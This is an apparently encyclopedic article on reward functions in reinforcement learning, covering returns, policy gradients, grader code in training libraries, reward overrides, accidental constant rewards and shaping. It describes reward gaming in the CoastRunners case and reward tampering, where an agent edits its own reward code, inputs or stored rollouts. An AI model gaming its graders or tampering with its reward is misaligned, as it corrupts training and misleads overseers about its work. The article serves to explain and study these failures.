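# Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning and What Happens When They Are Hardcoded or Overridden

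## Reward, return and policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. After the program acts, a rule called the reward function assigns a number, the reward, and a training procedure makes the behaviour that led to high rewards more likely. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train programs that play board games and control robots, and AI companies use it to improve large language models that have already learned to predict text.

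A reward function is formally a fixed part of the problem definition, but in practice it is a program that people, and sometimes the learning system itself, can edit. The effect of an edit depends on distinctions that the usual phrase "the agent optimises reward" obscures.

### Agent, environment and return

The agent is the system that learns and chooses actions, and the environment is everything it interacts with. At each step, the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward. An episode is one complete run of this exchange. Gymnasium, a widely used open-source library of practice environments, implements the environment's side of the exchange in a single function, `step()`, which takes an action and returns an observation and a reward. The action might represent moving a robot or, in an example from the Farama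 Foundation's *Basic Usage*, making a trading decision.

Suppose a robot has a parcel to deliver and can reach the door in three correct steps. The episode ends when the robot delivers the parcel or after the tenth step, whichever comes first, so the robot may deliver late or not at all. The intended reward is the reward the robot would get if the program matched its designers' purpose. Here the designers want the parcel delivered, so the intended reward is 1 on the step that completes the delivery and 0 on every other step.

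Gymnasium includes a similar task, the Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake*, in which a player crosses a grid of ice. The player gets 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, including falling through a hole. The small version of the grid allows 100 steps. In Gymnasium, an episode terminates when something in the task ends it, here reaching the goal or falling in, and is truncated when it reaches the time limit. The parcel episode terminates on delivery and is truncated at the ten-step limit.

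The standard mathematical form for such a task is the Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it by five elements, $\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, R, \gamma \rangle$. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions. $P$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. $R$ is the reward function, which assigns a number to each combination of state, action and next state, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything relevant to what comes next. For the robot, that includes its position and, because of the time limit, the number of steps it has already used. None of the five elements represents the code that computes $R$ or anyone who might change it. A theorist modelling an agent that can rewrite its own reward program has to include that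 program in the state.

An agent that looked only at the next reward would see no difference between a first step towards the door and a first step away from it, since both earn 0. What counts is the return, the sum of the rewards from some time $t$ onwards, with later rewards possibly discounted:

$$G_t = R_t + \gamma R_{t+1} + \gamma^2 R_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k}$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward for the action taken at time $t$, and every reward after the end of the episode is 0. The return is the plain sum of the rewards when $\gamma = 1$ and only the immediate reward when $\gamma = 0$. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and the robot starts at $t = 0$, delivery on the third step gives a return of $0.9^2 = 0.81$, delivery on the tenth gives $0.9^9$, or about 0.39, and no delivery gives 0. Without discounting, both deliveries give a return of 1, so any preference for speed comes from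 the discount factor and not from the parcel reward.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability to each action in each state. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's parameters, written $\theta$. A value function gives the expected return from a state when the agent follows a given policy. An action-value function gives the expected return when the agent takes a particular action first and then follows the policy. An action's advantage is its action value minus the value of the state. Suppose the robot turns the right way at the start half the time and then goes straight to the door, but never arrives after a wrong turn. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the starting state has a value of 0.405. Turning the right way has an action value of 0.81 and an advantage of +0.405, while turning the wrong way has an advantage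 of −0.405. These values are expected returns under a particular policy and reward function, so they change when either one changes.

The same terms apply to language models. In the simplest case, which Davis and Recht (2025) describe in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, the model is the policy, the prompt is the state and the whole response is one action. An outside source, such as a crowd worker or a checking program, labels the response good or bad, for a reward of 1 or 0. The episode is one step long, so discounting has no effect. A model that runs commands, reads the results and tries again has episodes of many steps, like the robot's.

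### Two meanings of "hardcoded"

Programmers hardcode a value when they write it directly into the source code instead of having the program read it from a file or compute it as it runs. Applied to rewards, the word refers to two different situations.

A hand-written reward is a rule that people coded, rather than one that a system learned from data such as human ratings. The parcel rule is hand-written, but the number it returns still depends on what the robot does. A constant reward has the same value whatever the agent does. For example, someone could replace the parcel rule with a line that returns 1 on every step. A learned reward can also be constant, as when a scoring model breaks and gives 0.7 to every input.

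The default reward in *Cart Pole*, the best-known exercise in the Farama Foundation's Gymnasium, is both hand-written and constant. The agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on top of it, and receives a reward of 1 for every step, including the one on which the pole falls. An episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart runs off its track or after 500 steps. The return still varies, because it equals the number of steps in the episode. An optional setting changes the reward to 0 on ordinary steps and −1 on the terminating step, which is also hand-written but not constant.

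### What "the agent optimises" can mean

The phrase can refer to the criterion for ranking policies, the direction in which training pushes the policy, or a goal that the trained policy pursues. These three can differ even when nobody alters the reward function, though people often assume that they coincide.

Comparing policies by expected return requires no learning. Given a reward function and a discount factor, anyone can compute the expected return of a policy, even one that nobody has trained. The choice of discount factor matters as much as the choice of reward. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) gives a small example in which the agent can take a reward of 1 immediately or a reward of 2 two steps later. With $\gamma = 1/2$, the early reward is worth 1 and the late one 0.5, so taking the early reward is the best policy, but without discounting it is the worst.

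Training moves the policy's parameters a little at a time, and what it climbs depends on the update rule. The basic rule for language models, in Davis and Recht's notation, is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, Z\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

averaged over a batch of sampled responses. The gradient term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes response $y$ to prompt $x$ more likely. The weight $Z$, which practitioners call the advantage, sets how far to move and whether to move forwards or backwards, and $\eta$ is a small step size. If $Z$ is simply the reward, this is REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, and on average it climbs the expected reward. It can strengthen only what turns up in the samples, so a model that never produces a correct answer gets nowhere.

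Most current algorithms use some other $Z$. Davis and Recht show that with rewards of 0 and 1, this amounts to choosing a different objective. Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers a given question correctly. REINFORCE optimizes the average of $p$ over the questions. Rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the model only on its correct answers, optimizes something close to the average of $\log p$. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each answer against others to the same question and divides by the spread of their rewards, optimizes something close to the average of $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. Under REINFORCE, one more percentage point of success counts the same on a question the model gets right 10% of the time as on one it gets right 50% of the time. Under the logarithm it counts five times as much on the harder question, and under the arcsine about 1.7 times as much.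 The program that marks the answers is identical in all three cases. A model flexible enough to answer everything correctly would end up in the same place under each objective, but a model that cannot do everything will improve on different questions first. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to plain $p$.

In the true gradient of the discounted return, the contribution of step $t$ carries a factor $\gamma^t$, which popular implementations leave out. Nota and Thomas prove that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function, so it may not be gradient ascent on any objective. Their proof uses a symmetry of smooth gradients. The rate at which the component for one parameter changes with a second parameter must equal the rate at which the component for the second changes with the first. In their two-step example, these rates differ for every $\gamma$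 below 1.

Nota and Thomas also construct an example in which the update moves towards the worst possible policy. The discount factor is 0, and one parameter controls the choice between two actions in every state. In the first state, action A gives 2 more reward than action B. In the second, A gives 4 less immediate reward but leads to a large later reward, so the total from there on is 98 for A and −98 for B. Because $\gamma = 0$, the later reward does not affect the update, and because the outer factor is missing, the second state has as much weight as the first. The update therefore favours B until the policy almost always picks it, which minimises both the discounted and the undiscounted return. This is a constructed example, and real algorithms have other modifications that the proof does not cover. In one-step episodes the missing factor equals 1, so omitting it changes nothing. Still,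 Nota and Thomas reviewed eight papers behind widely used algorithms, and only one acknowledged leaving the factor out.

The trained policy's goal is defined by what the finished network does, especially in situations that training did not cover. The classic example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent runs from left to right past enemies to reach a coin. In the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The reward function was not flawed. As *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) stresses, the agent got a reward if and only if it collected the coin. But on the training levels, "get the coin" and "run to the end" earned the same rewards, so the rewards gave no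 basis for updates to favour one over the other.

In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) made training more varied by scattering the coins over the last fifth of the level, and the resulting agent went for the coin wherever the testers put it. Reward can also shape a learned decision rule quite finely. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) trained models from rewards alone on information-gathering tasks and compared their choices with several known strategies. Models rewarded for the final outcome behaved most like a planner that looks ahead to the end, while those rewarded for each step's immediate gain behaved most like a strategy that looks one step ahead.

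The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* offers a test for whether a policy has reward itself as its goal. It defines a "reward optimizer" as a policy that reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. Such a robot would rather collect its 1 while still holding the parcel than deliver the parcel for 0. Under the intended reward, delivery and the 1 always arrive together, so the robot never faces this choice, and its training record is the same whichever it pursues. The post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* raises the general worry that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes later, depending on what motivated it.

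An override is a change that replaces the reward the original program would have given. It can affect one of the three without affecting the others. Suppose someone edits the parcel program after training has ended. The new program may rank policies differently, but the robot behaves as before because no further updates change the network's parameters. If the edit comes during training, the next updates push the parameters in a new direction, while the designers' own criterion, a delivered parcel, stays the same. If an agent plans by consulting the reward program before each action, an edit can change its choices at once, without any training.

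Some overrides do not affect the reward, the return or the policy. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests, with a copy of each reward stored in a log file. If the agent raised the number in the log but not the one used in training, it would gain no influence over its later behaviour. The log would show a higher score, but the parameters would change just as they would have without the edit.

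## How a reward function is written and run

### From `step()` to a weight update

The parcel robot's reward fits on one line of code, but other lines determine what that line measures. According to the Farama Foundation's *Env*, the reference page for Gymnasium environments, `step()` returns the next observation, the reward, a flag for termination, a flag for truncation and a dictionary of diagnostic information. For the robot, the function might look like this:

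```python
class ParcelEnv(gymnasium.Env):
    def step(self, action):
        self.robot.move(action)
        self.steps += 1
        delivered = self.doormat.weight() > 0.5    # kilograms
        reward = 1.0 if delivered else 0.0
        truncated = self.steps >= 10 and not delivered
        return self.observe(), reward, delivered, truncated, {}
```

The variable `delivered` is also the termination flag. This code is the implemented reward function, the program that computes the reward. It tests whether the doormat carries more than half a kilogram, which matches the intended reward as long as only parcels land on the mat. A robot that rolled onto the mat while still holding the parcel would also earn 1.

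Calling `step()` does not train the agent. The example loop in the Farama Foundation's introduction to Gymnasium picks actions at random and never uses the reward, so the agent does not improve. Training needs further code that records the observations, actions and rewards. Practitioners call one recorded attempt at a task, from start to end, a rollout.

Suppose the robot delivers on its third step. The rollout's rewards are then 0, 0 and 1, and the return is 0.81, as before. The training program subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the expected return, from this figure. If the baseline is the starting state's value of 0.405, the first action's advantage is 0.81 − 0.405 = +0.405, and the update to the network's weights makes the robot turn the right way a little more often. The update is the same whether the 1 came from a parcel on the mat or an edited line of code, provided the recorded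 observations, actions and rewards are the same.

The observed reward is the number that reaches the agent or its training algorithm. It is normally the number that `step()` returned, but other code can change it before it gets there.

The flags affect training too. Until version 0.26, the library returned a single flag, `done`, however an episode ended. The developers split it because many algorithms estimate the rewards still to come after the last recorded step. That estimate should be zero after termination, but a truncated task could have continued and earned more. A wrong flag can therefore change the estimated return even if the reward line is correct. In Cart Pole, every step earns 1, so an episode's total reward depends only on when it ends.

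### Graders for language models

A grader is the program, model or person that scores an agent's work. For language models, developers usually plug the grader into a ready-made training program. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, publishes a widely used library of these programs called TRL. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the developer passes the reward function to the program as an argument, along with the model and a dataset of prompts. During training, the program samples several responses to each prompt (eight by default) and calls the reward function with the prompts, the responses and any other columns in the dataset, such as reference answers. The function must return one number per response but can compute it in any way. The simplest example in the documentation counts tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

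For mathematics, the usual grader is an answer checker. A short example in the same documentation searches the response for an answer inside `\boxed{}`, compares it with the reference answer character by character, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so a boxed "x = 2" scores 0 if the reference is "2". The ready-made checker in Hugging Face's *Reward Functions* instead parses both answers as mathematics before comparing them. The library also includes graders that ignore correctness. One gives 1 if the model has enclosed its reasoning in the required tags, and another subtracts up to 1 for repeated phrases. Hugging Face describes repetition as a common way for models to exploit rewards for length or format.

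The standard way to grade code is to run it against unit tests, small programs that call the code with known inputs and check the results. The reward can be the share of tests that pass, or 1 only if they all do. In one of TRL's examples, working code earns 1 and failing code earns −1. The tests measure only how the code handles the inputs that someone thought to include.

For qualities such as helpfulness, where no program can check the answer, developers often train a reward model. This is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a score. Its training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked the better one. In Mintlify's *reward trainer*, a copy of TRL's instructions for this step, the training loss is the Bradley-Terry loss:

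$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $r_{\text{chosen}}$ and $r_{\text{rejected}}$ are the scores of the better and the worse response, and $\sigma$ turns their difference into a probability. If the better response scores 2 and the other 0, the model assigns a probability of about 88% to the human choice. Adding 100 to every score would leave the loss unchanged, so a reward model's score is meaningful only relative to its other scores.

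A model judge is a language model that receives a response, often with written criteria, and returns a verdict or a score. It needs no training on preference pairs, and its developers can change the criteria by editing a prompt. Swift's *Reward Function*, a page from the documentation of another open-source training library, gives an example of a reward function that sends responses to a judge running as a separate service. The reward then depends on a program on another machine, which someone else may own.

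Hugging Face's TRL treats all these graders alike. In an April 2026 copy of its source file *grpo_trainer.py*, the program builds a table of scores with one row per response and one column per grader. It combines each row into a single reward, then compares that reward with those of other responses to the same prompt to get the advantage. Even when the grader is a neural network, the program runs it without recording gradients, so the update uses only the grader's score and no information about how the grader computed it.

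### Weighting, clipping and the penalty for drift

When there are several graders, TRL by default adds their scores, each with a weight of 1 unless the developer sets a different one. A grader that gives large scores can therefore outweigh the others. For example, if one grader gives 1 for a correct answer and another gives one point per token, a correct response of 100 tokens gets 101 and a wrong response of 180 tokens gets 180, so training would favour the wrong one. With a weight of 0.001 on length, the totals become 1.1 and 0.18. TRL also has an option that puts each grader's scores on a common scale within the group of responses before adding them. If these two responses were the whole group, the preferences for correctness and for length would then almost exactly cancel.

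Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives simpler settings for a run in the style of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025. They combine one reward for accuracy with one for format. If each is worth 1, a wrong answer in the right format still earns half the maximum.

Clipping replaces any reward outside a chosen range with the nearest limit, so that a few extreme scores do not dominate the updates. NVIDIA's documentation for *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo* describes a setting that clips rewards to an interval and then rescales them. A badly chosen range removes the differences between rewards that training relies on. If the only reward is the number of tokens and the range is 0 to 1, every response of one token or more gets a reward of 1.

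Many training runs also penalise the model for drifting too far from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The measure of drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. In the algorithm that Hugging Face's *RLOO Trainer* describes, the penalty is part of the reward itself:

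$$r = R(y, x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

$R(y, x)$ is the grader's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The fraction is the probability of the response under the current model, $\pi_\theta$, divided by its probability under the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The logarithm of this fraction, averaged over the current model's responses, is the KL divergence. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and is 0.05 by default. If training has made a correct response ten times as likely as under the reference model, the penalty is $0.05 \times \log 10$, or about 0.12, so training uses a reward of 0.88 instead of the grader's score of 1, even though nobody has overridden anything.

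TRL's GRPO program instead adds the KL penalty to the training loss, separately from the reward. The default coefficient is 0, which switches the penalty off, while the DeepSeek-R1-style settings use 0.001. The same reward function therefore produces a slightly different training objective in each of the two programs, even before any override.

### Where an override can enter

Someone can replace the reward without editing the line that computes it. The table traces the reward from the grader's inputs to the stored data. Software documentation seldom lists who may edit each component, so the last column is an inference from where the component normally sits.

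| Place | Example of an override | Who can normally make it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to the function | A brick on the doormat; an altered reference answer or test file | The agent, through its actions and any files it can edit; the maintainers of the dataset and tests |
| Function body | `reward = 1.0` in place of the delivery test | Developers with write access to the code; for a reward model, anyone who can replace its weights file |
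| Returned value | A judge service that starts sending 0.7 for every response | The operator of the service; developers of the code that receives the score |
| Wrapper or configuration file | A weight of 0 for accuracy | Whoever sets up and launches the run |
| Stored rollouts | A 0 changed to a 1 before the next update | The account that runs the training; administrators of the storage |

The inputs are the only part of a reward function that the agent must have some access to, because a grader can only score what the agent has done. The boundary between doing the task and altering the measurement depends on how developers set up the environment. TRL can create a small environment for each rollout and offer its public methods to the model as tools. The reward function reads the environment's state at the end. In Hugging Face's example, the prompts ask the model to increase a counter by a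 number from 1 to 6, and the reward, labeled a dummy in the code, is the counter's final value. A model asked to add 3 would earn more by adding 600. If a developer also gave this environment a public method for setting the counter directly, the model could call that too.

A change to the function body is often the easiest kind to find, since most teams keep a history of their code. A reward model is harder to inspect because it is a file of weights, which TRL loads from disk or an online repository. Anyone who replaces the file changes the reward without changing any code, and a reader cannot tell from the weights which outputs the new model scores highly.

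A wrapper is an object that surrounds an environment and alters what passes in or out. Gymnasium's source code has a class for wrappers that change the reward, which the Farama Foundation calls `RewardWrapper`. A few lines are enough to override the parcel rule while leaving its file intact:

```python
class AlwaysOne(gymnasium.RewardWrapper):
    def reward(self, reward):
        return 1.0

env = AlwaysOne(ParcelEnv())
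```

The original function still runs and computes the correct reward, but the wrapper discards it and returns 1 on every step. Testing `ParcelEnv` on its own would not reveal the problem.

A developer can also change the reward through configuration, with even less code. In Swift, the developer registers reward functions in a plugin file and selects one by name in the command that starts the run, so changing the name changes the reward. In TRL, setting a grader's weight to 0 removes its influence, but its scores still appear in the logs.

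When rollouts are stored, the effect of an override depends on which number it changes. TRL's GRPO program scores a batch of responses, immediately computes the advantages and keeps them in memory for the updates. Changing a stored advantage affects training, but editing the rewards in the logs does not, because they are a separate copy, as in the earlier log-file example. Some systems keep rollouts for longer. NVIDIA's library, for example, can train from a replay buffer, which stores rollouts for later use. If a replay buffer holds rewards from which the program has not yet computed advantages, editing those rewards can still change the weights.

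Researchers call it reward tampering when the agent itself changes the process that computes its reward, including the code or its inputs. In the usual arrangement, the agent can do this only through the inputs. But if a coding agent runs under the same user account as its trainer, it may be able to tamper with everything listed in the table, unless the developers have protected the files in some other way.

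Developers also write reward functions that change during training. TRL passes the function a measure of training progress, which a developer can use, for example, to accept rough answers at first and require exact ones later. The same response may then earn 1 on the first day and 0 on the last. This is not an override, because the schedule is part of the original program.

### How constants arise by accident

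A reward can become constant by accident. Graders run thousands of times on text nobody has seen before, and a crash can stop an expensive training run, so programmers often have the grader return a default value when it hits an error. If the same error occurs every time, every output gets the default value as its reward.

An exception handler is code that runs when an error occurs. The example reward function in *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) Trainer*, from EasyDeL, another open-source library, has a handler that catches every kind of error and returns 0. A misspelled variable name would therefore produce a 0 for every response whose scoring reached it, with no error message. The same function returns a fixed "default score" of 0.5 when it has no reference answer to compare with.

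Missing data can have the same result. TRL passes each dataset column to the reward function under the column's own name, and Hugging Face suggests writing functions that accept arguments they do not use. This is convenient but hides mismatches. For example, mindchain's *rewards.py*, a script shared on Hugging Face's site, has an accuracy function that looks for reference answers in a column called `output` and gives every response 0 if there is none. If a dataset called that column `answer`, the function would run without an error and score every response 0.

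A parser, the part of a grader that extracts the answer from the response, can also fail on every answer. The search pattern in TRL's short answer checker takes everything after `\boxed{` up to the first closing brace. This works for 2, but from `\boxed{\frac{1}{3}}` it extracts only `\frac{1`. The extracted text can never contain a closing brace, so no response can match a reference answer written as `\frac{1}{3}`. On a dataset of such fractions, the reward is always 0, even for a model that solves every problem. The ready-made checker handles the same fraction correctly.

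In TRL, a reward function can return `None` for responses it does not apply to, which is useful when one function grades mathematics and another grades code. In Hugging Face's example of this, as published in June 2026, the dataset labels programming tasks "code", but the grading function checks for "coding", so both functions return `None` for every programming task. TRL's April 2026 source code logs a warning when this happens, then adds up the scores with a function that skips missing values. Because there are no scores to add, correct and incorrect programs both get 0, while the mathematics rewards still work.

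A broken grader that uses unit tests can give every response a reward of 0 or every response a reward of 1. pytest, a popular test program for Python, exits with code 0 if all tests passed, 1 if some failed and 5 if it found no tests to run. If a folder is renamed and pytest can no longer find the tests, a grader that gives 1 for exit code 0 and 0 for any other code will fail every response. A grader that gives 0 for exit code 1 and 1 for any other code will pass every response. Both graders work correctly when their author tries them with a real set of tests.

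A broken grader that gives every response the same score can be hard to distinguish from ordinary results. TRL logs the share of responses that belong to a group with identical rewards, which Hugging Face explains as a group whose answers are all correct or all incorrect, but a broken grader produces the same reading. If it always returns 1, the model appears to have mastered the task, and if it always returns 0, the task appears to be too hard. The fault is even harder to see when another grader still works. If the accuracy score is stuck at 0 but the format score varies, the total reward rises as the model learns the format, so training appears to be going well. TRL's separate statistics for each grader would show the problem, because the accuracy score would have a standard deviation of zero.

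### CoastRunners

In each of these accidents, the program failed to compute the rule its author had in mind. In the best-known early case of a faulty reward, the code ran as written but the rule itself was flawed. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would think the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect success in the race, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for testing learning systems on racing games.

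The agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets reappeared after being hit. It steered the boat in a large circle and timed each lap to knock them over just as they returned. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it scored more than it could have by completing the course normally.

This is reward gaming, which means getting a high reward through a flaw in a reward function that is left intact. The agent did not touch the scoring code, and a programmer checking that code against the rules of the game would have found no bug. DeepMind (2020) analysed the targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward along the way that makes a task easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they have a particular form, known as potential-based. In that form, a designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, and moving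 from $s$ to $s'$ earns

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

When these rewards are discounted and summed, the terms for all intermediate states cancel. The total depends only on where the episode starts and ends, so an agent gains nothing by going in circles. The CoastRunners targets, by contrast, gave rewards again on every lap. The term "shaping" also fits the game only loosely because, by OpenAI's account, it had no direct reward for progress for the targets to supplement.

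The CoastRunners score depended on what the agent did, unlike a constant reward, and training succeeded in raising it. The agent scored 20 percent higher on average than human players, so it would have ranked as the better racer on OpenAI's benchmark.

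## Which behaviour a changed or constant reward makes best

A change to the reward may leave the same policy best or make that policy the worst. Comparing the policies' expected returns under the new reward shows which has happened, but not whether training will reach the best policy.

### Changes that keep the best policy

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Suppose the parcel robot gets 5 for a delivery instead of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, delivering on the third step now earns 4.05 instead of 0.81, and delivering on the tenth earns about 1.94 instead of 0.39, so prompt delivery is still best.

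Potential-based shaping, which came up in connection with CoastRunners, also keeps the order, provided that the potential $\Phi$ is 0 in every terminal state. Over an episode that starts in $s_0$ and ends after $T$ steps, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Potential-based shaping shifts the expected return of every policy by the same amount, because the agent has no influence over where it starts. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that such shaping always preserves the set of optimal policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that it also leaves the advantage of each action unchanged.

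Suppose the designers want to reward the parcel robot for progress towards the door, and there is no discounting. They set the potential to −0.5 times the number of steps left to the door, so the starting state has a potential of −1.5. Each step towards the door now earns an extra 0.5, and each step away loses 0.5. A direct delivery earns 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. A robot that wanders for six steps and delivers on the ninth also earns 2.5, because its gains and losses while wandering cancel out. A robot that runs out of time also gets the extra 1.5, provided that the potential is set to 0 when the time limit ends the episode, so every return rises by 1.5. If the programmer forgot to set the potential to 0 at the time limit, a robot that timed out one step from the door would earn 1 and a robot that timed out at the start would earn 0, although both had the same return under the original reward.

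Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. As De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026) put it in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems*, potential-based shaping is the only transformation that preserves the optimal policy "without assumptions on the MDP" (Markov decision process). Multiplying rewards by a positive constant also preserves it in every MDP, so the converse is best read as a claim about added rewards. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, even this version requires an assumption about the environment's transitions, which Jenner and colleagues weakened in 2022.

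For a single known environment, many more changes are harmless, and Skalse and colleagues characterise all of them. Let $R_1$ be the old reward function and $R_2$ the new one. The two have the same optimal policies exactly when there is a function $\Psi$ of the state such that, for every state $s$ and action $a$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_2(s,a,S') + \gamma\,\Psi(S')\big] \le \Psi(s)$$

with equality if and only if $a$ was an optimal action under $R_1$. Here $S'$ is the next state, which may be random, and $\Psi$ acts as the new value function. The condition allows $R_2$ to make any given mistake cheaper or dearer, as long as it remains a mistake.

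One of these harmless changes depends on chance. Imagine a slippery tile from which the robot slides left or right with equal probability, whatever it does. Adding 5 to the reward for sliding left and subtracting 5 for sliding right leaves the expected reward of every action unchanged. If somebody later moves the robot to a building where the tile tilts to the left, the same edit adds several points to the expected reward on that tile, which can outweigh the reward for the parcel. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that a change with no effect in one environment can give any expected rewards at all to the actions whose outcomes are different in another. Testing an edited reward function in a simulator therefore doesn't show that the edit is harmless in an environment where actions have different outcomes.

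### Changes that can replace it

Flipping the reward's sign reverses the ranking of behaviours. If the parcel program returns −1 for a delivery and 0 otherwise, a robot that never delivers earns 0, the maximum. With a discount factor of 0.9, delivering on the third step earns −0.81 and delivering on the tenth earns −0.39, so the fastest robot is now the worst. A single minus sign in the function body, or in front of a weight in a configuration file, is enough to cause this.

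A bonus that does not have the potential-based form may be harmless, but this isn't guaranteed. If the undiscounted example keeps the 0.5 for each step towards the door but drops the deduction for stepping away, a direct delivery still earns 2.5. The robot that wanders before delivering takes six steps towards the door and three away, so it earns 1 + 3 = 4. The best behaviour is now to wander for as long as possible while still delivering in time.

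Even a change that keeps all rewards in the same order can change the best policy. Suppose one route gives a single reward of 3 and another gives two rewards of 2, with no discounting. The second route is better, by 4 to 3. If someone squares every reward, their order stays the same and 0 stays 0, but the first route becomes better, by 9 to 8. This happens because a return is a sum, which depends on the sizes of the rewards as well as their order. The same problem affects reward functions learned from human comparisons. Noiseless comparisons show only which piece of behaviour is better, and Skalse and colleagues conclude that in some environments this is not enough to determine an optimal policy, even with unlimited data.

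### A constant on every step

A constant reward replaces the original rule altogether. If the reward is $c$ on every step, an episode of $n$ steps has the return

$$G = c\,(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}) = c\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}$$

or simply $cn$ when $\gamma = 1$. Nothing about the robot's behaviour appears in this formula except the length of the episode. What a constant reward makes best therefore depends on what ends an episode, and on whether $c$ is positive, negative or zero. Its size makes no difference, since replacing 0.001 with 1,000 is only positive scaling.

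For the parcel robot, this gives the following returns. Where the table does not mention discounting, there is none.

| Reward and episode rule | Delivers on step 3 | Never delivers | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 a step, every episode lasts ten steps | 10 | 10 | All tie |
| +1 a step, ends on delivery or after ten steps | 3 | 10 | Keep the episode going to the limit |
| −1 a step, ends on delivery or after ten steps | −3 | −10 | Deliver at once |
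| 0 a step, any rule | 0 | 0 | All tie |
| +1 a step, ends only on delivery, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 2.71 | 10 | Never deliver |
| $c$ once, when the episode is over | $c$ | $c$ | All tie |

With +1 a step and a ten-step limit, the best robot withholds the parcel for at least nine steps. Delivering it on the tenth step and never delivering it both earn 10, so they are equally good. With −1 a step, the robot behaves as the designers wanted, even though the program no longer checks whether anything is on the doormat, but only because delivery is the quickest way to end the episode. If falling down the stairs also ended the episode, and the stairs were one step away, falling would earn −1 and delivering would earn −3. In Frozen Lake, falling into a hole already ends the episode, as reaching the goal does, so with −1 on every step the best player would head for whichever was quicker to reach.

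The discount factor still matters when chance affects the length of an episode. Suppose the reward is +1 per step and the robot can choose between an episode of exactly 5 steps and a gamble that gives 1 step or 10 with equal probability. Without discounting, the gamble has the higher expected return, 5.5 compared with 5. With $\gamma = 0.9$, later steps count for less, and the certain 5 steps have the higher expected return, 4.10 compared with 3.76.

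Developers of language models usually give one reward per finished response. If that reward is always $c$, a correct proof, a wrong proof and an empty response all earn $c$, so every policy is equally good whatever the value of $c$. The same is true when a model takes many steps and receives $c$ only at the end, provided rewards are not discounted. If the discount factor is below 1, the best policy is to finish early when $c$ is positive and to delay when it is negative.

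Someone may also add a constant to a reward that otherwise still works. De Asis and colleagues observe that adding a large enough constant to every reward encourages an agent to prolong its episodes, and that subtracting one encourages it to end them as quickly as possible. In the parcel task it is possible to say how large. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that delivers on step $n$ and gets an extra $c$ on every step has a return of

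$$0.9^{\,n-1} + c\,\frac{1-0.9^n}{0.1} = 10c + (1 - 9c)\,0.9^{\,n-1}$$

If $c$ is less than 1/9, the bracket is positive and delivering on the third step is best. If $c$ is greater than 1/9, for example 0.12, the bracket is negative and it is best to wait until the tenth step, the last one allowed, and deliver then, because the delivery still earns a reward.

This is awkward for engineers, who often have good reasons to shift rewards. The paper by De Asis and colleagues concerns reward centering, which subtracts the average reward from every reward and can help an agent learn from fewer steps. In continuing tasks, which never end, the shift is harmless. It is in fact a case of potential-based shaping, with the same potential $b/(1-\gamma)$ in every state, which changes each reward by

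$$\gamma\,\frac{b}{1-\gamma} - \frac{b}{1-\gamma} = -b$$

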